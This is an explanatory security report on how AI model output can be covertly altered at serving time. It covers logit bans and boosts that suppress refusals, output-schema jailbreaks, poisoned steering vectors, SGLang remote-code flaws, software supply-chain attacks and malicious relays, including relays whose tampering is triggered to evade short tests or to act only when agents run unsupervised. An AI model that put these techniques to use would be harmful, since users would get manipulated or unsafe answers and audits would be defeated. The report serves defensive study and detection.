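The engine turns logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2.0 and 1.0. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the first token has a probability of 73% and the second 27%. A logit processor that adds 2 to the second logit raises it to 3.0, which swaps the two probabilities.

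Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by exp(b), or about 7.4 when b is 2. A boost of 2 therefore raises a token's probability from 20% to 65%, but from 0.01% to only 0.07%. Boosting the first token of a shoe brand's name would rarely have a visible effect in a conversation about history, but it could change which brand the model recommends when someone asks which running shoes to buy.

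Tests at temperature zero can also miss a boost, because the engine then always takes the token with the highest logit. Buyers often test at this setting because the results are easier to repeat. In the example above, adding 0.9 to the second logit would change nothing at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it would raise the second token's probability from 27% to 48%.

According to an earlier version of vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, each processor declared at start-up whether it could change the top-scoring token. When every request in a batch used temperature zero, vLLM skipped the processors that had declared they could not. A processor with a false declaration could therefore stay inactive during a temperature-zero test and still run in production when requests used higher temperatures.

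### Bans, boosts, grammars and watermarks

A ban sets a token's logit to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero and the probabilities of the other tokens rise in proportion. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Sure" 6% and "Here" 4%. If a processor bans "Sorry", the other two rise to 60% and 40%. The model may still refuse a few words later, but Xiong and colleagues found that steering changes the opening tokens most, which suggests that openings matter a great deal. A vendor could also ban a competitor's name. Such bans often miss some forms of a word, because a tokenizer may have separate tokens for the same word with a capital letter or a leading space.

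Boosting a token's logit can remove content as well as promote it. NVIDIA's *Control generated text using logits processor* includes a script that boosts the end-of-text token. One option applies the boost only after a full stop or a new line, so that a shortened answer still ends neatly. In a medical chatbot, the same edit could cut off warnings at the end of an answer, and the reader would have no sign that anything was missing. Conversely, setting a minimum length makes a model keep writing when it would otherwise have stopped after a one-sentence refusal. SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* warns that this setting can cause unintended behaviour.

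A grammar constraint bans every token that would break a required format. SGLang lets each request include one, as a JSON schema, a regular expression or a formal grammar. If the permitted answers don't include a refusal, the model cannot refuse. For example, if a schema requires a number for a drug dose, the model will output one even when it would otherwise have answered "I don't know". Whoever writes the schema can avoid this by allowing a refusal.

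Constraints of this kind can defeat safety training. In *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the harmful part of a request into the output schema and kept the prompt innocuous, so a filter that checks only the prompt would miss the attack. They report a 96.2% attack success rate over five sets of harmful requests, on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. The risk does extend to closed models, because their providers also let customers specify a schema.

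A watermark is a pattern in word choice that lets someone detect that a model wrote the text. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), the previous token determines which part of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the processor adds a fixed amount to the green tokens' logits. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a text with 130 almost certainly carries the watermark.

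The watermark is meant to be neutral about content, but it may affect how often a model refuses. In the simplest form of the method, the preceding token determines which tokens are green. The token before an answer is always the last token of the chat template, so the same opening words are green in every conversation. If "Sure" is green and "Sorry" is not, the watermark favours compliance at the start of every answer. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested two watermarks on four models and found that watermarking made models less safe in some cases and too cautious in others. An operator who adds a watermark therefore needs to repeat the safety tests.

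### Who can supply the code

The three serving systems differ in whether a logit processor can come only from the operator or also from the sender of a request.

| System | What the operator installs | What a request can carry |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Processor code, loaded at start-up | Settings for processors already loaded |
| SGLang | Nothing, beyond switching the feature on | The processor's code, in serialized form |
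| NVIDIA Dynamo | A built-in test processor, switched on by an environment variable | No custom processor through Dynamo's own interface so far |

vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* sets out the stricter design. The operator names a processor on the command line or installs a package that registers one, and nobody can add another after the engine has started. A request can then pass settings to it, such as the number of a token to force. Installing a package is enough to activate its code, because vLLM always loads every logit processor that an installed package registers. General plugins at least have an optional list of approved names.

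A vLLM processor can also read the tokens of the prompts and answers in the current batch, not just the scores, so it could boost a brand only when the user has mentioned shopping. It handles many users' scores together, and vLLM reuses a finished request's slot for a new one. If the processor doesn't reset its settings for each new request, one customer's banned words could carry over to the next customer in the slot.

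In SGLang, the operator can start the server with `--enable-custom-logit-processor`, which the project's documentation describes as "disabled by default for security". A client can then write a processor in Python, convert it to text and send it with a prompt. This lets researchers try a new decoding method without restarting the server, but the server has to rebuild and run code sent by clients.

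Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating serving engines, has no general loader for outside processors yet, but it does have a test processor. When an operator turns on the test processor, Dynamo also turns on SGLang's custom-processor option, so an operator who leaves the test on could have that option enabled without having chosen it. This doesn't expose the server by itself, because an attacker would still have to reach an SGLang endpoint that accepts custom-processor code.

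### CVE-2026-7304: a request that could run code on the server

In 2026, the security group Antiproof found that SGLang did not validate the processors it received. When the option was enabled, anyone who could send the server a request could run their own program on it without a password. Antiproof's *three rces in sglang* rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The option was off by default, but Antiproof says SGLang's documentation recommended it for serving two popular model families, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

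Antiproof told the maintainers on 10 March. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified them on 2 April and published its warning on 18 May, 69 days after Antiproof's report. In the warning, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), CERT/CC reported that the maintainers had not responded and that no patch was available, and it advised operators to keep the service off untrusted networks.

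CERT/CC and Antiproof disagree about which servers are at risk. CERT/CC's note says all three flaws it covers require SGLang's multimodal generation mode, which produces images and video. Antiproof lists that condition for only two of them. For the third, CVE-2026-7304, it says an attacker needs only the option and a reachable generation endpoint.

Antiproof is almost certainly right. It dates CVE-2026-7304 to version 0.4.1.post7 and the two multimodal flaws to 0.5.5, a much later release. SGLang's example of sending a processor uses Llama 3 8B, a text model. CERT/CC's later note, *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), describes the custom logit processor and the multimodal scheduler as separate interfaces. Operators who serve only text should therefore not conclude from the May note's wording that they are safe.

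The sources also list different affected versions. OSV's *SGLang* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) give a range from 0.4.1.post7 to 0.5.12. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026), the official record, lists only version "5.10", which is probably a typo for 0.5.10. The range is more credible because it matches the finder's account of which version introduced the flaw.

OSV lists 0.5.12 as the last SGLang version known to be affected, and as of 1 July it listed no version as fixed. GitLab's page still said in mid-June that no solution was available. SGLang had reached 0.5.22 by October, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), which concerns a different flaw. A later release may have fixed this vulnerability, but none of these records shows that one did. Operators should assume that newer versions are vulnerable while the option is on, unless the maintainers say otherwise or someone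 has checked the code.

By July, the maintainers had begun to replace pickle, the unsafe format behind several of SGLang's flaws, but CERT/CC found that pickle was still the default for the messages the change covered. Changing the format may not be enough for custom processors, because they run a function that the client has written, and that function can be harmful however it is delivered. vLLM's arrangement is a more dependable remedy, since the operator installs the code and clients only choose settings.

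On 30 July, CERT/CC disclosed six more SGLang flaws, again without patches, and described its continued attempts to coordinate with the project as "unsuccessful".

### What an attacker gains from running code in the engine

NEAR AI (2026), which hosts models for customers who want privacy, reported that an intruder took over one of its servers in November 2026 through a code-execution flaw in SGLang. The company did not name the flaw, and SGLang had several that year, so it is unclear whether the breach involved CVE-2026-7304.

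From that server, the intruder reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. The intruder could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them on 8 November. These included requests in NEAR AI's confidential mode, which uses special hardware to keep data from the machine's owner. The hardware did not protect these requests because the intruder's code was running inside the protected area, in the engine that had to read them to answer them.

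NEAR AI did not report that the intruder had altered any answers, but code running in the engine could do so, for instance by attaching a hook that adds a steering vector. This would leave the weight files unchanged, and the operator might find no steering file on the disk.

### Token faults at Anthropic in 2025

A fault in token selection can be hard to explain even without an attacker. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three overlapping infrastructure faults after users had complained for weeks that its Claude models were giving worse answers.

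The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first, this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

The other two faults changed which tokens the models produced. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare, and some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. Around the same time, new code for quickly finding the most probable tokens exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. Because of the bug, the code returned the wrong tokens for some batch sizes.

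The compiler bug dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, in effect an accidental token ban. They added a workaround, which hid the deeper problem until they removed the workaround about eight months later. The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

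Anthropic's routine evaluations did not catch the decline. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users had complained about, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports look contradictory. An operator trying to explain odd answers from a vendor's closed logit processor might lack the source code and the staff who know the system, both of which Anthropic had. A malicious vendor would also choose changes much harder to notice than Thai characters in an English reply.

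## What do attacks on software packages and plugins show?

Attacks on ordinary software packages show that outsiders can get malicious code onto AI servers through suppliers the operators already trust, sometimes within minutes of an update. Nobody has publicly reported a malicious steering layer in real use, so these attacks are the best available evidence of how one might arrive. They are less useful for predicting how anyone would notice it. Most of the malicious packages stole passwords and access keys, which leaves files and network connections for investigators to find, whereas a harmful steering vector may leave neither.

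### LiteLLM, March 2026: a theft that began with a security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a company send requests to dozens of AI services in a single format. It often stores the company's access keys for all of them, which makes it attractive to thieves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index that Python's installer, pip, downloads packages from.

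The attack began with Trivy, a scanner that thousands of projects use to check their software for security holes. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes the sequence of events. In late February, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole an access token. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 release tags of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. Projects that referred to the component by one of those tags then ran the malicious code without changing anything themselves. The real scan still ran afterwards and produced its normal output.

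LiteLLM used the scanner Trivy in its build process. According to OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed an access token, and two malicious releases followed. The attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI, so LiteLLM's public source code did not contain the malicious code.

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 hid malware in a file that runs when someone loads the gateway's server component. Version 1.82.8, released 13 minutes later, added a `.pth` file. Python reads these files every time it starts and runs certain lines in them as code. The malware therefore ran with every Python program in that environment, including programs that never used LiteLLM. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys for AI services, encrypted them, and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that did not belong to LiteLLM. It also installed a backdoor that checked the attackers'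 server every 50 minutes for a new program to run.

A `.pth` file would also bypass vLLM's list of approved plugins, `VLLM_PLUGINS`, because Python runs `.pth` files from installed packages at startup, before vLLM reads the list. Leaving an installed steering package off the list stops vLLM from loading the plugin, but the package may already have run other code.

The attack came to light because the malware crashed a laptop at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools. An engineer was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with a plugin that depended on LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026) dates the download of version 1.82.8 to 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the attackers uploaded it. The `.pth` file started a second Python process, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026)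 describes this as a bug in the malware. Trend Micro's researchers think that without it, the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

An automated scanner may have been quicker. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) includes a finding by OpenSSF's Package Analysis project, which runs new packages and watches what they do. The finding is timestamped 11:15 UTC, 23 minutes after version 1.82.8 was uploaded. If that is when the scanner flagged the package, it did so well before any user reported it to PyPI, and people kept downloading it for about two more hours.

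The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM and may not have known that the plugin needed it. A steering plugin can be installed on a vLLM server in the same way.

### How long were the March releases available?

PyPI's own figure, 2 hours and 32 minutes, is the most reliable. Other accounts range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, but PyPI carried out the quarantine and had the records. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. (The two add up to a minute less than the total, presumably through rounding.)

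The 40-minute figure comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), whose latest dated entry is from 30 March, three days before PyPI published its report. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with a quarantine at 11:25 UTC. That quarantine time is hard to reconcile with PyPI's timeline. The first malicious version went up at 10:39, which on PyPI's timeline puts the first user report at about 11:58, half an hour after the quarantine time FutureSearch gives.

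The five-hour figure probably comes from the same notice, in which LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they may be affected. LiteLLM gave that period so users could check their installations, and may have made it long to be safe. Trend Micro's "approximately three hours" looks like PyPI's figure, rounded.

The download counts also differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in the first 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or some 258,000 times in that time. Downloads of the malicious versions therefore equaled about 46% of the expected installs. The affected installs did not specify a fixed version, so they took the newest release.

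FutureSearch also found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency would have accepted a malicious version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the software with everything it needs) were safe because its developers had fixed the version of every dependency.

The extent of the resulting harm is less clear. Download counts can overstate the number of victims, since an automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in August that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although the headline, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, presents the exposure as certain.

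LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate, and rebuilt its release process. PyPI advised developers to lock their dependencies to known files and to use a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days.

### LiteLLM, October 2026: the official pipeline signs the malware

The new release process did not prevent a second attack in October, seven months later. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) lists what LiteLLM had added since March, including a separate repository for releases, signed Docker images and PyPI's Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, a project's build pipeline uploads releases using short-lived tokens, so there is no long-lived token to steal. This would probably have prevented the first attack, as FutureSearch argued in March, but it did not stop the October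 attacker, who took over the pipeline.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives LiteLLM's account:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. The team removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation.
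3. The attacker then ran workflows in LiteLLM's repositories that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off protections on the release repository and pointed the pipeline at malicious source code.
5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

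*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) supports the date of the earlier break-in. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), the malicious source was in a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen.

Normally, an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release. The team had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish more often. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

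The malicious version was on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. LiteLLM learned of it after about 80 minutes, and Park credits the security company Upwind with the first report. Unlike in March, the public Docker images were also malicious, and they stayed up for almost an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. An operator who relied on the official image because it was safe in March could have been compromised in October.

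Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads from Wiz, a cloud security company. Wiz also found that, about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

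Checking the signature on LiteLLM 1.107.0 would not have exposed the malware, because LiteLLM's real pipeline had signed it, but comparing the package with the public source code would have. Singh (2026) made this comparison in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* and found three extra files in the installable package. The source package did not contain those files, and its only visible sign of the attack was one added line in the build settings.

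Automated review can miss this kind of change. OSV's record lists 1.107.0 as malicious but also quotes an assessment from the security scanner Amazon Inspector, which found no credential theft or backdoor in that version. Amazon's tool may have examined the source package. An operator vetting a steering plugin should inspect the exact file that pip will install, since a review of the project's GitHub page would have found nothing wrong with LiteLLM in either March or October.

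### A version that Mistral never released

In May 2026, the same kind of attack hit an AI company's own software. TeamPCP published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the Python library for the services of the French AI developer Mistral, on PyPI. It was numbered 2.4.6, a version Mistral had never released. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the incident as part of a campaign that hit two packages on PyPI and more than 170 on npm, the equivalent index for JavaScript. Aikido Security, which monitors packages, discovered the campaign on 11 May.

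The malware ran when a program on a Linux machine imported the library. It downloaded a second file, named `transformers.pyz` to look like part of Hugging Face's widely used `transformers` library, and ran it in the background. The second file stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and API keys. On machines that appeared to be in certain regions, it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. PyPI quarantined the whole `mistralai` project, which also cut developers off from the legitimate versions.

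Malware of this kind does nothing until something imports the package that contains it. A vLLM server imports its steering plugins every time it starts. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and never imports Mistral's library. Similarly, an operator who only needs to add a fixed vector at one layer could write the few lines of code required instead of using a vendor's package.

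### Publishers who earned trust first

The LiteLLM and Mistral attackers published under names that belonged to someone else, while the people who published the malicious versions of `postmark-mcp` and xz had the right to publish releases of those packages.

`postmark-mcp` was a connector that let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A developer with no ties to Postmark copied the company's open-source connector and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

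The security company Koi reported the change about a week later, after its monitoring had flagged the new version's behaviour. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi estimated that around 300 organisations were using it, based on a guess about how many downloads led to real use. The developer deleted the package from npm, but people who had already installed it had to remove it themselves and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

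Of these cases, this one is most like a vendor turning a good steering layer into a bad one. The tool kept working, so users had no reason to look at it again. A reviewer who compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have seen the added line. Comparing two versions of a steering vector would be much less useful, because nearly all of the numbers change whether the vendor recomputes the vector from better example texts or adds a push towards a brand.

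The xz attack took far longer to prepare. xz Utils is a set of compression tools found in almost every Linux system, and one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions in late 2021. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was publishing releases by 2023. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor that could let whoever held a secret key run commands on some Linux servers through SSH, the standard tool for remote login.

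Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, made the backdoor public on 29 March 2024, almost five weeks later. While testing a database, he had noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. By then the malicious versions had reached test releases of Fedora and Debian but few production systems. Linux distributors went back to older versions. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

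The attackers had hidden most of the backdoor in binary files that looked like damaged archives for testing the compression software. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public repository. Reviewers accepted the test files because a compression project needs such files and nobody expects to be able to read them. A steering project likewise needs vector files that nobody expects to be able to read. A contributor could spend two years fixing bugs in a steering library and then replace one of its ready-made vectors, and other developers would have no obvious reason to question a file of decimals.

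The xz case is weaker evidence about how likely such an attack on a steering library is. An attacker would spend years compromising a component installed on millions of servers, but no steering library is nearly that widely used.

### Model files that run code

Hugging Face has hosted many files that run code on the computer of anyone who opens them, usually because they use the pickle format. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on the site. One opened a connection that gave a remote party control of the victim's machine. Some of the uploaders may have been researchers testing the site's defences. JFrog did not show how many people had loaded the files.

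Hugging Face already scanned uploads with a tool called Picklescan, which lists the functions a pickle file would call and flags dangerous ones. In early 2025, ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious models that Picklescan had missed. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual format and broken them partway through. Picklescan stopped with an error, but Python runs a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, so it ran the malicious part at the beginning before reaching the break. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report and updated the scanner. Later in 2025, JFrog disclosed three more ways to bypass Picklescan, one of which only required changing the file's extension.

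By the end of 2025, Hugging Face was combining Picklescan and an antivirus program with scanners from outside companies, including JFrog and Protect AI. These tools can find known viruses and suspicious function calls, and they examine some other formats that can carry code. They are useful against copied or careless attacks, but code hidden in a new way can still get through until someone updates the scanners. Changes to the software that opens the files help more. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default loads only plain data such as tensors and refuses most other objects. The safetensors format stores only numbers and labels.

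All of this applies to a steering vector saved as a pickle file, and a similar weakness underlies SGLang's flaw with custom logit processors. But these scanners look for code, so if an attacker puts a poisoned vector in a safetensors file, every scanner will correctly report no malware, and the vector will still weaken refusals.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks down

These incidents apply directly to steering plugins, which are Python packages that operators install from the same index and with the same installer as LiteLLM. Someone who steals a plugin publisher's account can do everything the LiteLLM attackers did. The server may also install the plugin as a hidden dependency or update it automatically.

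For vectors, the routes of entry carry over well, but the ways of discovering an attack mostly do not. Four of the incidents have clear dates:

| Incident | What led to the discovery | Time from release to discovery | Would a three-day delay have protected users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A bug that crashed a laptop | 1 hour 19 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A report from a security company | About 80 minutes | Yes |
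| `postmark-mcp` | A monitoring tool that flagged new behaviour | About a week | No |
| xz | Slow logins | Almost five weeks | No |

A poisoned vector would not crash a laptop or slow down a login, because adding it takes the same computation as adding a clean one. It creates no new process and contacts no outside server, so network traffic would look normal. LiteLLM's maintainers could tell users to search for `litellm_init.pth` and for connections to two domains. A vendor that discovered a poisoned vector could publish the file's hash, but an operator who had not heard of the problem would have nothing unusual to search for.

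This also weakens the case for waiting before installing an update. A three-day delay protects one user because other users install first and something goes visibly wrong for them. With the poisoned lowercase vector that Aidakhmetov and colleagues built, the first users would see lowercase text, as advertised. The delay would help only if someone tested the vector on harmful requests during those three days, and there is no sign that anyone does this routinely for shared vectors.

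In other respects, a vector is easier to deal with than malware. A vector in a safe format cannot read passwords, spread to other machines or remain active after it is deleted. Stolen credentials keep working until someone replaces them, and the October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that still worked more than four months after it leaked. Once an operator removes a harmful vector, the model returns to normal with the next request, provided the server has not stored results from steered prompts.

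Finding out which answers the vector changed is the harder part. A company can list the keys that were on an infected server and replace them all, but it can't take back a dangerous answer or a biased recommendation. It can identify the affected users only if it recorded which vector was active for each request.

None of these incidents is direct evidence that attackers want to steer models. Where their purpose is clear, the attackers wanted credentials, private emails or control of machines. In October, attackers had access to many servers that handled AI requests, and the first known use of what they stole was to look for AI models they could run at someone else's expense. Malware on a gateway can rewrite answers, as a dishonest relay can, and malware on a serving engine can add a steering vector. No public evidence shows that the LiteLLM attackers did either.

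This is partly because a stolen key is worth money whoever it belongs to, and a package with 15 to 20 million installs a week yields many keys. A thief who compromises a steering plugin would probably use it to steal credentials too, because that pays better than changing answers. Brand promotion remains the most obvious motive for tampering with a vector, and `postmark-mcp` suggests that having few users would not be much protection against it. The connector had only about 1,500 downloads a week, and its developer still added the line.

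## Can a customer tell that a third party has altered a model's output?

A customer can often tell that a service's answers differ from those of the model it advertises, sometimes by spending less than five cents. Finding out why they differ is much harder, and a change that affects only a few topics will probably go unnoticed. Signatures and secure hardware can protect an answer on its way to the customer, but neither shows whether a steering layer influenced the model as it wrote.

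The best field evidence comes from relays, which pass requests and answers between customers and model providers. People use them to save money, to reach many models with one account, or to get a model that is unavailable in their region. A relay decrypts every message before forwarding it, so its operator can read and change any of them.

### Two field studies of relays

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and found the other 400, which were free, in public online communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the paper, describes the method. The researchers opened an account with each relay and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox. They gave the agent realistic tasks, ran every command the relay returned, and watched for suspicious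 network connections and file changes. They looked in particular at tool calls, the instructions that make an agent run a command or install software. They counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a tool call to use an attacker's command or package.

One paid relay and eight free ones did this, about 2% of the sample. The researchers also sent planted credentials through the relays. Someone later used the Amazon cloud keys that 17 of the free relays had handled, and another free relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

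Two of the nine malicious relays would have passed a short test. One began tampering only after 50 requests. The other rewrote commands only when the agent was running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. Other relays may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

The 2% figure does not apply to relays in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and the study left out enterprise services. The result for paid relays is also very imprecise. Even if the 28 relays had been a random sample, finding one malicious relay among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%.

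Customers may not know which relays handle their requests, because one relay can buy access from another. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that customers typically configure only the first relay and cannot see the others. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other operators began sending their customers' traffic through them. This traffic came from 440 coding sessions, 401 of which ran commands without asking the user first.

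In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both more closely. They chose questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official service's. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that did not. The difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). At one relay, however, the model offered as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% on the official service.

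The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. They flagged six services both times, but seven of the 35 relay-model combinations gained or lost a flag. At one relay, GPT-6 Astra's deficit shrank from 18 percentage points to less than one. Some of these changes may be noise, since the researchers did not measure how often flags appear or disappear when nothing has changed. A single audit is therefore weak evidence of how a relay will behave weeks later.

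Wu and colleagues found no malicious content in 3,332 answers to coding and setup questions. However, four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the requests had disabled tools, and none did so in the second round.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. If one in 28 paid relays injected malicious commands, a random sample of 20 would contain none 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent only single, harmless requests, without the running tools or planted credentials that might trigger an attack. They excluded relays that lacked an English interface or accepted only cryptocurrency, which probably ruled out much of the market that Liu and colleagues sampled.

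One of their simplest checks was to compare token counts. For a question that the official service counted as 36 input tokens, two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. The relays may have added a long hidden prompt or reported false numbers. The check would not reveal a steering vector, because steering vectors add no tokens.

### Why steering is harder to spot than a relay's edits

Most relays that tamper with an answer act on finished text, changing either the request before it reaches the model or the answer after the model has generated it. A steering layer acts while the model is generating the answer. If a relay rewrites a tool call, the provider's original exists at least briefly, and someone could compare the two. Steering leaves no original to compare, because the model generates only the steered answer.

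There is at least one exception. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested four kinds of relay attack on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. In the most sophisticated, the relay regenerates the provider's answer one token at a time. It runs the model on two inputs, the customer's request alone and the same request with a malicious command and instructions to include it. It then mixes the two sets of next-token probabilities:

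p = αp(injected) + (1 − α)p(clean)

If the next token has a probability of 80% with the injected input and 2% with the clean one, mixing the two with α = 0.5 gives it 41%. The effect is much like that of a malicious logit processor. The relay needs the model's token scores, and the easiest way to get them is to run an open model itself. None of the four agents resisted any of the four kinds of attack without added safeguards.

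Relays therefore provide good evidence that some third parties tamper with models' output when they have the chance, but almost no evidence of how often anyone does so by steering.

### Comparing a service with a reference

A customer who sees only text can still use statistics to look for changes. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, sets out the basic method. The customer collects one sample of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, then tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. Even two samples from the same model will differ somewhat because its output is partly random, so the test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

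Suppose a customer asks a trusted copy of the model and the service to choose red or blue, 100 times each. The trusted copy chooses blue 60 times and the service 40 times. If the two were the same model, a difference at least this large would occur only about 0.5% of the time, according to a chi-squared test, so the customer has good reason to think something has changed.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test from five questions of this kind, which ask the model to choose a letter, number or colour. They sent each question 50 times, computed a p-value for each, and combined the five p-values so that one very clear difference could outweigh four unclear ones. They tried the test on all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models they examined at different budgets, the test was right more than 99.5% of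 the time with 250 requests. An audit of one of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The reference sample, which the customer can reuse, cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

A dishonest service might recognise odd questions about letters and colours and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore used ordinary prompts from real conversations. Their test works as follows:

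1. Send 100 different prompts to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted local copy of the model.
3. Score every answer by how high its tokens come in the local model's ranking of likely next tokens.
4. Find where the service's answer falls among the local answers. If its score is higher than 30 of the 100, its rank is 0.30.
5. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

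The test needs few requests to the service, but it works only for models whose weights the customer can obtain and run.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Zhu and colleagues simulated services that sent from 0% to 100% of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the power over that range. They used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

| Change to the model | Average power |
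|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 |

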